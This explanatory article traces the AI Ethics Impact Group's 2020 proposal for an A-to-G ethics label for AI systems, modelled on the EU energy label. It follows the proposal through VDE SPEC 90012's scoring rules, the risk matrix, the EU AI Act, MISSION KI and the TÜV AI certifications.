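# The AI Ethics Impact Group's proposed A-to-G ethics label for AI systems

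## What did the AI Ethics Impact Group propose, and why a label?

The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed the AI Ethics Label in its April 2020 report, *From Principles to Practice*. The label would give an AI system a separate letter grade for each of six values, including transparency, privacy and justice. It was modelled on the European Union's coloured A-to-G energy label for appliances such as fridges and washing machines. The grades would describe the system itself, unlike notices that mark a picture or text as AI-generated.

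### The group and its complaint

Two German organisations led the group: VDE, an association of electrical engineers that also develops technical standards and tests products, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that runs a project on the ethics of algorithms. Work began in October 2019, according to *From principles to practice* (2020), a notice from the University of Tübingen, one of the member institutions. The report lists seventeen authors, including philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and specialists in technology assessment, which studies the likely effects of new technologies on society. Most worked at universities and research institutes in Tübingen, Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Darmstadt and Kaiserslautern, two came from the think tank iRights.Lab, and none came from a company that builds AI systems.

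Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project for VDE, was also convening European and international standards groups on AI at the time. That helps to explain why so much of the report reads like a draft for a standards committee. The Stuttgart computing centre HLRS also belonged to the group. In its account, *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, Hallensleben said the group had timed its work for the public consultation on the EU's White Paper on AI and had been talking to European Commission staff for months.

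The AI Ethics Impact Group began from the complaint that AI ethics had plenty of principles and hardly any way of checking them. The group put the number of sets of guidelines in circulation at well over a hundred, and nearly all of them named privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. People agree that an algorithm should not discriminate, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination and how to find out whether it is happening. The group argued that until this is settled, developers fear new red tape without knowing what to do, watchdogs have nothing to measure, and legislators do not know what to write into law. The Bertelsmann Stiftung had a similar problem with its own nine principles, the Algo.Rules, published in April 2019. A year later it admitted that it still faced the challenge of getting them put into practice.

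The complaint is fair but slightly exaggerated. An expert group advising the European Commission had already been piloting a checklist for AI developers, and the 2020 report recommends those pilots as a source for a first screening. But a checklist that a developer fills in privately does not help a buyer compare two products, and enabling such comparisons was a large part of the AI Ethics Impact Group's aim.

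The group turned down two alternatives to a label, according to Andreas Kaminski, a philosopher at HLRS who helped write the report. The first was to build ethical rules into the algorithms. Kaminski thought that no set of rules would find international agreement across all uses, and he added in a later interview with the University of Stuttgart that many of the rules people live by are unwritten, such as how to merge in heavy traffic. The second was to rely on ethics boards inside companies, which he expected to become "pro forma and ineffective" before long. According to the report, rules that govern only a company's procedures carry a similar risk because they invite "fig leaf behaviour", above all from big vendors with well-staffed compliance departments.

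The group also rejected a plain pass-or-fail seal. In a policy brief for German politicians, VDE (2021) called such a seal oversimplified and good at most for "ethics washing". These reasons are all judgements by experienced people, and the group offered no studies to support them. But they explain why the group proposed a graded rating of the product that outsiders can check.

### Six letters and no total

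The 2020 version of the label gives a system a separate letter for each of six values. An A means the system fulfils the value completely or almost completely. The group suggested five to seven levels. Fewer would hide real differences between systems, and more would make the label hard to read at a glance. The letters are based on the VCIO model, which breaks each abstract value down into questions with checkable answers.

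The label has no overall grade. HLRS defends this on practical grounds, saying that transparency may matter little in an industrial process and a great deal in medical care, so a buyer needs to see the transparency grade separately. The group also mentions early on that transparency can conflict with privacy, since opening a system's data for inspection can expose the people whose data it is. An overall grade would have to set how much privacy a gain in transparency is worth, and apply the same weighting to every hospital, bank and factory.

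Some of the six values are broader than their names suggest. The group used "transparency" to mean that people can learn where a system's data come from and how its model reaches results, in terms that suit the audience. An explanation that only a programmer can follow does not help someone whose application the system rejected. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body takes responsibility for the system in advance, and that someone compensates the victims if it does harm, even when no one is clearly at fault. Privacy is mainly about personal data. Developers should use such data only for a stated purpose and with consent, and people should be able to correct, delete or withhold their data.

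The group's definition of justice covers what most guidelines call fairness or non-discrimination, as well as the "hidden" labour behind AI. Many systems learn from examples labelled by hand, often in specialised firms in Asia where, the group noted, workers frequently lack a minimum wage and other protections. One of the eighteen questions in the report's worked example for justice asks whether anyone has evaluated these working conditions, and the best available answer is that an external body has. Taken literally, the question allows a developer to give that answer even if the evaluation found dreadful conditions. The group called its examples work in progress, so this is a flaw in a draft, but it shows how easily a check on a procedure can replace a check on what the procedure was meant to assess.

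Reliability means that a system performs as intended and withstands attackers. The group treated it as an ethical issue as well as a technical one because failures can hurt people. Environmental sustainability covers the electricity that data centres and models use and the disposal of obsolete hardware. To address disposal, the group suggested a right to repair.

The group wrote that it chose these six values by building on "a meta-analysis of relevant publications" and looking for basic requirements for preventing harm and serving the public. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, that analysis drew on more than 100 guidelines. For details, the group's report refers readers to a review of AI guidelines by Thilo Hagendorff, one of the report's seventeen authors. The report does not include a count of how often each value appeared or a list of the candidates the group rejected. Five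 of the six correspond closely to values that, by the group's own account, nearly every guideline contains. Environmental sustainability does not, so its frequency in the guidelines can hardly explain its inclusion, and the group seems to have judged that it belonged on the label. The group invited European standards committees to refine both the selection and the names.

### How the energy label works

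The EU has had an energy label since 1994. Most people know it as a coloured scale with an arrow. The comparison with AI depends on how the arrow's position is calculated.

For fridges, the rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019). A laboratory runs the appliance at room temperatures of 16 °C and 32 °C, averages the electricity it uses per day and scales the result up to a year. A formula then gives a reference consumption for a fridge of that volume with those kinds of compartment. The energy efficiency index is the measured use as a percentage of the reference use:

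index = 100 × (measured yearly use ÷ reference yearly use)

A fridge that uses 150 kilowatt-hours a year against a reference of 250 has an index of 60. The class follows from a table:

| Class | Energy efficiency index |
|---|---|
| A | 41 or less |
| B | above 41, up to 51 |
| C | above 51, up to 64 |
| D | above 64, up to 80 |
| E | above 80, up to 100 |
| F | above 100, up to 125 |
| G | above 125 |

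So this fridge is a C. Each boundary is about a quarter higher than the one before it. The reference grows with the size of the appliance, so a large fridge in class C can use more electricity than a small one in class E. The label therefore also gives the yearly consumption in kilowatt-hours.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) makes the EU energy label compulsory. The manufacturer or importer must supply an accurate printed label with every unit, and the dealer must display it where customers can see it, both in shops and online. Suppliers must also register each model in an EU product database before they sell it, a duty that began on 1 January 2019, according to the European Commission (2021). The supplier is responsible for the accuracy of the letter grade and doesn't need an independent body to approve it beforehand, but national authorities can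 test products and order them off the market.

The scale has had one serious breakdown. Manufacturers improved their appliances until, for some products, an A no longer identified the best, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. Meanwhile the bottom classes emptied, partly because separate "ecodesign" rules had banned the least efficient models. Nearly everything on sale then had some kind of A. The top class also varied by product type, so customers could not be sure whether an A was the best grade available. BEUC (2017), the European consumer organisation, cited research in which people were less motivated to choose the top class once the simple message "buy A" had gone.

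The 2017 regulation therefore brought back a closed scale from A to G. Fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and electronic displays moved to it on 1 March 2021, and lamps followed on 1 September. The letters fell sharply even though no appliance had got worse. The European Commission's *In focus* (2020) warned shoppers that an A+++ fridge could become a C and an A++ dishwasher an E. Tumble dryers did not change over until 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission.

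To keep the top classes from filling up again, the Commission must set a new label so that it expects no product to reach class A at the start and most models to take at least ten years to get there. It must review the scale if it estimates that the technology can still improve and that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B together. The standard for an A on a fridge can therefore rise as products improve, whereas an A on the AI Ethics Label always means near-complete fulfilment of a value, and the 2020 report contains no rule for tightening it.

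### What the group wanted to borrow

The group took its plain A-to-G scale from the European energy label. When it published its design, the law had already prescribed a return to that scale, but fridges in European shops still carried the older grades with plus signs, such as A+.

The obvious attraction of a label was that consumers already knew the energy label. In a survey that the Commission cited in 2020, 93% of consumers recognised it and 79% said that they considered it when buying an appliance. VDE promised that AI ethics would become as easy to read as the efficiency class of an electrical appliance. The group also wanted the label to influence the market. If purchasing departments could filter a catalogue by letter, developers with good grades would gain customers and others would have a reason to improve. The group asked the Commission to prepare legislation that would give the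 AI label a legal status similar to the energy label's. In an article on the project, the University of Stuttgart called the energy label well established but "far from perfect", because manufacturers can optimise for it.

The energy label's design is harder to borrow, because the 2017 regulation forbids suppliers and dealers from putting labels that mimic it on other products. It is debatable whether six scales side by side would count as mimicry, and the group did not discuss it. The measurement is even harder to borrow. The most important quantity for a fridge is its energy use, which any competent laboratory can measure in kilowatt-hours. Justice and accountability have no such unit, so the group had to construct a substitute.

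The energy label describes an appliance, and the ecodesign rules ban appliances that are too wasteful. The AI Ethics Impact Group kept this division of labour. Its AI Ethics Label would describe a system, in the group's words, "without also deciding what is acceptable and what is not". The group's example is software that estimates how likely a convicted criminal is to reoffend. The software would get the same six letters whether a court used it in parole hearings or a prison service used it to plan support after release. Regulators and users would then use a separate chart, the risk matrix, to help them judge whether those letters are good enough for the purpose. In the report's closing diagram, circles on the label mark the letters a system has earned, and blue lines mark the letters needed for a particular use.

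The label does not completely separate a system from its use. Kaminski told the University of Stuttgart that the concept always evaluates an application in its specific context, which is true of the label and the risk matrix together but not of the label alone. Under environmental sustainability, the group also suggested that a system might be valued for its good effects, such as spotting illegal fishing boats in satellite images, and those effects depend entirely on how it is used. The label's description is not neutral either, and the group openly acknowledged that deciding what counts as evidence of justice already involves taking a moral position.

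## How does evidence about a system become a letter?

### From transparency to a logbook

The VCIO model takes its name from its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency states a general ethical concern, which nobody can check directly. A criterion defines what counts as fulfilling or violating the value. An indicator is a question whose answer shows how far a system meets the criterion, and observables are the graded answers an assessor can choose from. One chain in the 2020 report's transparency table runs like this:

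| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Best observable | The developer logs all training and operating data and tracks every version |
| Middle observable | An intermediary, such as the data supplier, does the logging and tracking |
| Worst observable | Nobody logs, controls or documents the data |

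Suppose a company trains a system on photographs from a supplier. If the company itself logs every photograph and every later change to the collection, it gets the best answer. If only the supplier keeps such a log, the company gets the middle one. An auditor can check which answer applies by asking to see the log, which is much easier than judging whether the system is "transparent".

The criterion is about disclosure, but a developer who logs everything and shows the logs to nobody still gets the best answer to this question. Other indicators in the table cover who can see information about the data, so the secrecy would count against the system there. The same logs can also count toward two of the six letters, because the accountability table has a question about logging the design process with almost the same three answers.

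The AI Ethics Impact Group argued that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People have to decide, for example, whether developers should keep logs and whether a supplier's log is worth less than the developer's own, because the idea of transparency does not logically imply either. Each decision is partly a moral one, which the group called the "normative load" of all four levels. The group illustrated this with a lake, an example from the work of Christoph Hubig, who co-wrote the report. Everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want less phosphate in it than people who fish there, because the fish depend on a food chain that needs phosphate. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely, but the people who use the lake have to negotiate whether a low reading deserves an A or a G.

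The group did not get far with its own negotiation. It filled in tables for only three values, with 12 indicators for transparency, 18 for justice and 14 for accountability, and described the other three values in prose. It called the examples "neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct application in the field". In the tables, it ranked the answers by shades of colour without assigning letters, so nobody could have used them to grade a real system.

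### Averages or minimum requirements

An assessor needs a rule for combining dozens of answers into one letter. The 2020 report discusses two. The first is to average the answers, as schools do when a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. The second is to set minimum requirements, as water quality ratings do, so that a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is.

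For each letter, the minimum-requirements rule sets a minimum level for each indicator. A value such as transparency receives the best letter for which every indicator reaches its required level. In the strictest version, an A requires an A on every indicator, a B requires at least a B on every indicator, and so on, so the worst answer decides the rating. A softer version could award an A for transparency if a system had the best answer on the origin of the data but only a middling one on whether a mediator exists to settle disputes.

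The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements because it regarded the indicators as necessary conditions for an ethical system. A good answer to one could therefore not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, checking for bias achieves nothing if the developer ignores what the check finds.

That argument is strong for bias but weaker for much of the rest. The accountability table includes questions about whether there is an ombudsperson and whether people can pass on information anonymously, and a company might manage well with only one of these. The group partly conceded this when it noted in its transparency table that a widely used and tested model might not need additional testing, which lets one good answer substitute for another. In a footnote, the group also allows for "compensation" between indicators and for "killer" effects, where one result beyond an agreed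 limit overrides the others.

The group admitted that once a system has a B, its provider has little reason to improve a single indicator further, because the label would not show the improvement. To address this, the group proposed adding a "+" for a certain number of indicators above the minimum. This would reward effort, but it is an odd choice given that the EU energy label was about to drop its own plus signs.

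The strictest version also hides differences among the systems that get a G. A system with the best answer to seventeen of the eighteen justice questions and the worst answer to one would get the same G as a system with the worst answer to all eighteen. A committee could avoid this with less strict thresholds, but the group did not set any. It suggested either assigning a letter to each answer or starting with each letter and deciding what it should require. It wrote that both approaches would need extensive negotiation with all stakeholders.

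### The 2022 specification

The negotiation that followed was smaller. On 25 April 2022 VDE published VDE SPEC 90012, a standard written by a consortium as a possible basis for a label, now called the AI Trust Label. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) lists a project group of seventeen experts. Ten came from companies: four from the chemicals firm BASF, three from Siemens, two from the software company SAP and one from the testing company TÜV Süd. The others came from universities in Karlsruhe, Tübingen and Darmstadt, the Steinbeis Institut and iRights.Lab. Christoph Peylo of Bosch was one of the two initiators.

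It matters who took part if every line of the tables involves a moral choice, as the AI Ethics Impact Group had argued. Five of the seventeen had also co-written the 2020 report, but the list includes no consumer organisation or trade union. VDE published no draft beforehand, and its procedure for such documents does not require all potential stakeholders to take part.

The consortium produced complete tables for five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The tables list 53 indicators under 15 criteria. Fairness replaced justice, and environmental sustainability no longer has its own letter but is one of the three criteria for fairness. The IEEE Standards Association (2024), the standards arm of an international engineering association, announced a later specification that builds partly on this one and returns to six headings, including "social and environmental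 well-being".

The indicator on the origin of data now has five possible answers. An A requires a structured datasheet that details who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. A datasheet with gaps earns a B, patchy information without a datasheet earns a C, and a general note on the data's origin earns a D. A developer with no documentation gets a G, and the grades E and F are not used. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also renamed the criterion "documentation of data sets" and put access to the documentation under a separate criterion, so keeping a log is no longer confused with showing it to someone.

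Other weaknesses remained. A developer still gets credit for evaluating the working conditions of the people who label data, whatever the evaluation finds. Most of the other answers also describe what the developer has documented, examined or planned. Only one indicator, the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development, depends on a measured quantity. A grade of B requires at least 99%, and a G means less than 20%.

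To combine the answers, the assessor turns each letter into a score. An A counts as 0, and each step down adds one point, so a G counts as 6.

The assessor then works through each criterion in three steps:

1. Check any negative anchor, an indicator that represents a necessary condition. If it has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops. With an F or better, it counts as an ordinary score.
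2. Check any positive anchor, an indicator that represents a sufficient condition. If it has an A, the whole criterion gets an A. With anything lower, it counts as an ordinary score.
3. Otherwise add up the scores, divide by the number of indicators that apply, and round to a whole number. A half rounds up, towards the worse letter.

The assessor averages and rounds the criteria in the same way to get the letter for the value. Anchors have no separate role at this second stage.

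Assessors can skip some indicators when they don't apply, such as questions about how a human takes over from the system if nobody is supposed to take over. They leave a skipped indicator out of both the sum and the number they divide the sum by. If two indicators pursue the same aim by different means, the better answer counts. If a product contains several datasets or models, the worst answer among them counts for each indicator.

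Everywhere else, VDE SPEC 90012 uses the averaging that the 2020 report had advised against. The AI Ethics Impact Group reasoned that indicators could not offset one another because all were equally important and necessary. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also reasoned from equal importance, but concluded that the assessor should average the criteria. Whether averaging is appropriate depends instead on whether a good result in one area makes up for a bad result in another, and the specification contains no argument that it does.

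Averaging eases the incentive problem, since improving any answer can help raise the letter. But it also treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from F to G, although nobody has measured either step.

### The same answers under different rules

An invented example shows how much the letter depends on the rule. A value has two criteria with two indicators each. The indicators score A and A in criterion 1, and B and G in criterion 2.

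| Rule | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest minimum requirements | A | G | G |
| 2022 average | A | E | C |
| 2022 average, if the G is on a negative anchor | A | G | D |

In the second row, criterion 2 averages (1 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which rounds to 4, an E. The value is then (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2, a C. In the third row, the negative anchor forces criterion 2 to 6, a G, and the value is (0 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3, a D. This veto therefore lowers the criterion by two letters but the value by only one.

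It is also unclear which indicators act as vetoes. The specification's tables label one indicator, how anonymous the data are, as a positive anchor. If the developer can justify that the dataset contains no personal data, the whole criterion on protecting personal data gets an A, which is reasonable because there is no personal data to protect. The tables label no indicator as a negative anchor, but the lecture slides *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) use the question about the origin of data as an example of one, because the other questions about the data presuppose an answer to it.

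The rule for combining indicators can change the grade. Suppose a developer has no record of where the data came from but gets an A on the other eleven transparency indicators. Without an anchor, the documentation criterion averages 3, and the transparency value is (3 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75, which rounds to a B. A buyer who sees that B would be unlikely to guess that nobody knows the origin of the data. With a negative anchor, the criterion scores 6 and the value is 1.5, which rounds to a C. The strictest minimum rule would give a G.

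Yes-or-no questions can swing an average further. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, describes the scheme as "not a yes/no checklist", which is true of 51 of the 53 indicators. The other two have only an A and a G. One of them asks whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and it is the only indicator in its criterion. It therefore decides a third of the privacy letter. Suppose the other two privacy criteria both score C:

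- with a yes, (0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33, a B
- with a no, (6 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 3.33, a D

The yes-or-no answer on legal compliance moves the privacy rating by two letters, and an organisation that complies with most of the law has no middle answer to choose. A law-abiding organisation therefore cannot get lower than an E for privacy, even with a G on both other criteria, while an organisation that breaks the law could in principle still get a C. The other yes-or-no indicator, on technical documentation, has less effect because it is one of eight in its criterion and can move that criterion's rating by at most one letter.

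An indicator's weight depends on how many other indicators share its criterion. Reliability has two criteria. Protection against attacks is one of eight indicators in the first, so it makes up a sixteenth of the reliability score before rounding. The plan for what happens when the system fails is one of only two indicators in the second, so it makes up a quarter. The failure plan therefore counts four times as much as protection against attacks, though nothing in the specification indicates that anyone intended this.

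The scoring gives its most awkward result for fairness. All seven questions about fairness during development, including those about bias, belong to one criterion, while working conditions and ecology have a criterion each. A system with a G on all seven and an A on everything else would score (6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2, which is a C for fairness, because the A grades for working conditions and ecology raise the average.

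### Should one failure sink the whole value?

In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) tried to fix the rule. All three work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Rafaela Hillerbrand co-wrote the 2020 report. They kept the averages but questioned whether only a G should trigger the negative anchor and whether the anchor's effect should be limited to the criterion.

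Martin and colleagues' main case is a robot that searches for radiological hazards ahead of emergency crews. In one fictional scenario, the robot gets a D for its protection against attacks because its makers have only partly defined the security measures. Under the 2022 rule, a D counts like any other score, but Martin and colleagues argued that anything below a C should count as failure because lives may depend on this robot. In their modified tables, the value above this indicator still gets a B if the failure stops at the criterion, but gets a D if the failure carries up to the value itself.

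They did not think that every failed criterion should make the whole value fail. In a second scenario, the robot detects people of colour 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time, and they argued that failing this criterion should mean failing the whole value. For an entertainment app that swaps faces in photos and does worse on pairs with different skin tones, they accepted that averaging might be reasonable, provided that the low grade for non-discrimination remains visible. The robot example also exposes a gap in the tables, because none of the seven indicators on fairness during development limits how far a system's accuracy may differ between groups. A developer could measure the robot's disparity, document it thoroughly and still give good answers on these indicators.

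Martin and colleagues concluded that assessors must reconsider the anchors, the minimum scores and how far a failure reaches for each system and each intended use. This gives more sensible verdicts on the robot and the app, but it makes the letters harder to compare, because two products may get a B under different rules. It also requires the assessor to know what a system is for before grading it, whereas the 2020 label was supposed to describe the system first and leave its uses to the risk matrix.

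## Who was meant to use the label, would it be compulsory, and what was adopted?

The AI Ethics Impact Group meant the label for manufacturers, regulators, consumers and organisations that buy AI systems. They would all see the same six letter grades but use them differently.

A buyer would first check the planned use against a short checklist, which the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed to show whether the use raises ethical issues. If it doesn't, as in an industrial process that hardly affects anyone's life, the buyer can stop there. Otherwise the buyer places the use on the risk matrix and works out which letters the system needs. Suppose a city wants software to rank applications for public housing and decides on at least a B for justice and transparency. It can write those minimums into its tender and use them to filter suppliers' catalogues. Once the software is running, the city can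 cite its letters as evidence that it acts ethically.

A manufacturer would use the matrix in the other direction, considering the likely uses of its product and deciding whether to sell it only for harmless ones or aim for the better ratings that riskier uses require. The group expected good ratings "recognised worldwide" to give manufacturers an advantage. This was ambitious, since no country had adopted the label.

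Regulators could require the label for riskier uses and set minimum letters, while leaving harmless uses alone. Consumers would compare products and decide what they would accept or pay for. This works for someone choosing between two voice assistants, but a job applicant does not choose the software an employer uses to sort applications, so the applicant would have to rely on the regulator's minimum letters for protection. The group also wanted the risk matrix to alert consumers to sensitive uses, but it did not explain how they would come across it.

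The group also proposed that regulators decide what to do when two values conflict. Regulators would rank the values for each kind of use, in negotiation with the people affected, and users could then apply their own preferences. Suppose a clinic could make a diagnostic system more reliable by keeping patients' records for longer. The group would ask whether this limits what people can do later, and whether they can still judge their own decisions and the system's. Those are sensible questions, but the regulator would still have to decide whether a C for privacy is good enough.

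### The risk matrix

Tobias Krafft, one of the report's authors, and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig had developed the matrix in 2019 for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. Its horizontal axis shows how badly a system could harm people, organisations or society. The group listed three things to consider:

- the effect on fundamental rights, equality or social justice, including possible deaths
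- the number of people affected
- the effect on society as a whole, as with personalised political news, even if nobody can point to direct damage

The vertical axis shows how much people depend on the system's decision, and it also has three factors. "Control" is whether a person decides if the output takes effect. A shopper can ignore a recommended item, but an automatic emergency shutdown at a nuclear power station happens without anyone's approval. "Switchability" is whether people can change to another system or avoid such systems altogether. "Redress" is whether they can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time.

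The group illustrated the matrix with a single recommendation algorithm. Using it to choose clothing adverts for a shop falls in the bottom left corner, because little can go wrong and customers can ignore the result. Using it in a health system to decide who gets which medicines or therapies falls near the top right. Search results, job adverts and election adverts fall in between.

The example is slightly oversimplified, because the clothing and therapy versions could get different letters. The group noted that the versions would differ in their training data, and several of the questions used to determine the label are about training data. A manufacturer would therefore need to have each version rated.

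Neither axis measures how likely a system is to fail. The group refused to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, because that could rate going out without an umbrella before a storm the same as a nuclear accident. It argued that some harms are unacceptable because they threaten people's ability to act at all. A carefully built system and a carelessly built one therefore get the same class if they do the same job. That is reasonable as long as the label's reliability grade shows the difference.

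The matrix has five classes:

| Class | What the group recommended |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating required; an analysis after the fact in doubtful cases |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
| 2 | Disclosure of the input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and quality claims that others can verify |
| 3 | Only decisions that people can understand, with data and learning methods open to expert scrutiny |
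| 4 | No AI permitted |

The group expected most AI systems to fall into class 0. Class 3 also covers systems that operate without the knowledge of the people affected. The group says people cannot fully understand how deep neural networks work, so the condition for class 3 would exclude a large share of current AI. The group's example for class 4 is autonomous weapons. A developer could move a system from class 4 to class 3 by reducing the possible harm or people's dependence on the decision.

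Regulators would draw the boundaries between classes and set the minimum ratings for each. The group suggested that a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. How strict this is depends on how the indicator ratings are combined. Under the strictest minimum-requirements rule, a single C among the 44 indicators for transparency, justice and accountability would rule a system out. VDE SPEC 90012 averages the ratings instead, so a system could get a B for transparency even with no record of where the data came from.

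### Voluntary or compulsory?

The group designed the label so that companies could adopt it voluntarily or regulators could make it compulsory for uses above class 0. Ideally, EU legislation would give it a status similar to the energy label's. Unlike new fridges, which all need an energy label, most AI systems would need no rating.

The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 already mentioned labelling, but the group worried that its wording left room for a simple quality mark, which a product either has or lacks. The group also called the White Paper's division of uses into high-risk and low-risk an oversimplification. It wanted four or five levels based on a few criteria that apply in every sector, which would make separate rules for each sector mostly unnecessary. Standards committees would work out the technical detail, and legislation would give their standards "teeth"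 by referring to them.

The group left open who should verify the grades. A footnote offers the "initial hypothesis" that grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves, presumably because few companies would falsely claim a low grade. But if the law required a B or higher, every system that qualified would need an independent assessment, and self-declaration would hardly matter.

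The split could also make the lower letters harder to interpret. A small company with a good product might declare an E because it can't afford an assessment. A buyer could not tell whether the system was poor or just hadn't been independently assessed. Fridge makers avoid this problem by declaring every class themselves, but that works only because a laboratory can repeat the measurement.

### The Franco-German label

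An attempt to put a label on the market began in October 2022, when a German consortium led by VDE agreed with Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for critical products and services, to create a joint label in 2023. Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022) lists 13 founding partners on the French side, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. The German side had ten partners, most of which had helped write VDE SPEC 90012.

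The partners planned to combine their work into one set of required features, evaluation methods and performance indicators, and later to offer the label across Europe. They wanted to tie the label closely to harmonised European standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law. The label could also be extended to cover sustainable development.

Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE predicted in its announcement that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, in Europe and elsewhere. ChatGPT was released seven weeks after the agreement and gained hundreds of millions of users without the label.

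It is unclear whether the partners ever issued the label. VDE did not mention it in *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), which announces a different, purely German standard, or in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which advertises assessments under that standard. These omissions suggest VDE's priorities had changed, but they are weak evidence about what happened in 2023.

### What the EU AI Act requires instead

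The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require letter grades, but it resembles the group's proposal in other ways. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024), in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, describe the Act's four risk classes and additional rules for general-purpose AI, and stress that it regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The EU therefore moved beyond the two classes that the group had criticised. The Act also bans some uses, as class 4 would, but it does not apply to military systems, so it does not cover the group's example of a class 4 use.

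For high-risk systems, the Act relies on the CE marking, which already appears on products such as toys and phone chargers. According to TÜV SÜD, which sells help with the procedure, the manufacturer completes the technical documentation, confirms that the product meets all applicable rules, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the marking on its own responsibility. For products in higher risk classes, a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products, must verify the result.

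A buyer can't use the CE marking to tell an excellent system from one that barely complies. In that respect it is close to the simple mark the group had warned against. But the group also wanted regulators to set minimum requirements, which the Act does, although it has no scale for rating systems above the minimum.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). VDE notes that the Act contains only transparency requirements for limited-risk systems. This leaves a large market in which providers that want to prove their systems' quality have to do so voluntarily.

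### MISSION KI

Germany's main attempt to fill that gap began as a plan for a voluntary test seal, which VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced. The federal digital ministry paid for MISSION KI, and acatech, the national academy of engineering, ran it. VDE worked on the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS and two specialist AI-testing organisations. They presented it in Berlin in November 2025, together with an online testing portal. The standard is mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

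According to *MISSION KI*, another entry in the OECD's catalogue, the standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and keeps the VCIO model. It has six headings, as in 2020, but human oversight and cybersecurity now have their own, and accountability and environmental sustainability no longer do.

To assess a system, a company first describes what the system is for and where it will run. It then analyses how much protection that use needs and classes each need as high, moderate or low. Next, it grades the system from A to D, where D means that the system does not meet a requirement. Finally, it compares the grades with the target for each need. A high need, for instance, requires an A.

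The OECD entry gives the example of software that distributes electricity. Transparency matters most there because operators and authorities must be able to find out why power went where it did. Discrimination is a minor concern because the decisions are based on technical data. The standard lets companies leave out some headings under set conditions, but they must always assess reliability.

The result is a pass or a fail. In the newer of the OECD entry's two descriptions, every criterion has to reach its target, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. This is much closer to the minimum requirements of 2020 than to the averages of 2022. The older description compares the result with the target only once for each value, which could hide a weak criterion.

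MISSION KI combines in one procedure what the 2020 proposal had split between the label and the risk matrix. A buyer can take a pass to mean that the provider's measures seem adequate for a particular use, which six letters alone could not show. But two systems with very different grades can both pass if their uses have different targets. VDE had itself dismissed pass-or-fail seals as oversimplified in 2021. Setting targets by use partly addresses that objection, and the assessment report still shows how far a system meets each requirement. VDE expects public buyers to compare products on this basis, though they would need to read the reports to do so.

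The checking is weaker than the group intended. MISSION KI is a self-assessment with optional outside validation, so a company can award itself an A, whereas the 2020 footnote would have required an independent assessor even for a D. The standard calls for documents and technical tests to support the grades. VDE sells support in which its consultants and the customer take turns working on the assessment and write up the results together, which may be a great help to a start-up but is hardly independent.

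A result is valid only for the version that the company assessed. It lapses if the purpose changes, if outside conditions shift substantially or if the developer modifies the system significantly. Unlike a fridge manufacturer, a provider that often makes major updates would need frequent reassessments. There is little evidence yet of how many companies use the standard. The OECD entry lists no use cases, but it relies on users to submit them.

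### Certificates from the testing companies

Independent assessment has developed separately, through the TÜV companies, which test products such as cars and lifts. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced that the German TÜV companies were piloting a joint AI certification and planned to offer it from the end of the year. By late November, the start of regular operation had moved to 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilot partners included the Baden-Württemberg police.

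The programme has three certificates, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes without mentioning any letter grades:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- **AI Risk Coverage** examines the risks of a specific use and checks, through documents and site visits, how the provider limits them.
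- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

The choice depends on the use and its risks. A buyer can therefore tell from a certificate's name what kind of check the system has passed, but not how well it did.

There is some evidence that the public prefers outside checks. Hesse reports a survey of 1,009 people in Germany in which 55% said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and only 6% named the manufacturers. The survey comes from the TÜV association, whose members sell such checks, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

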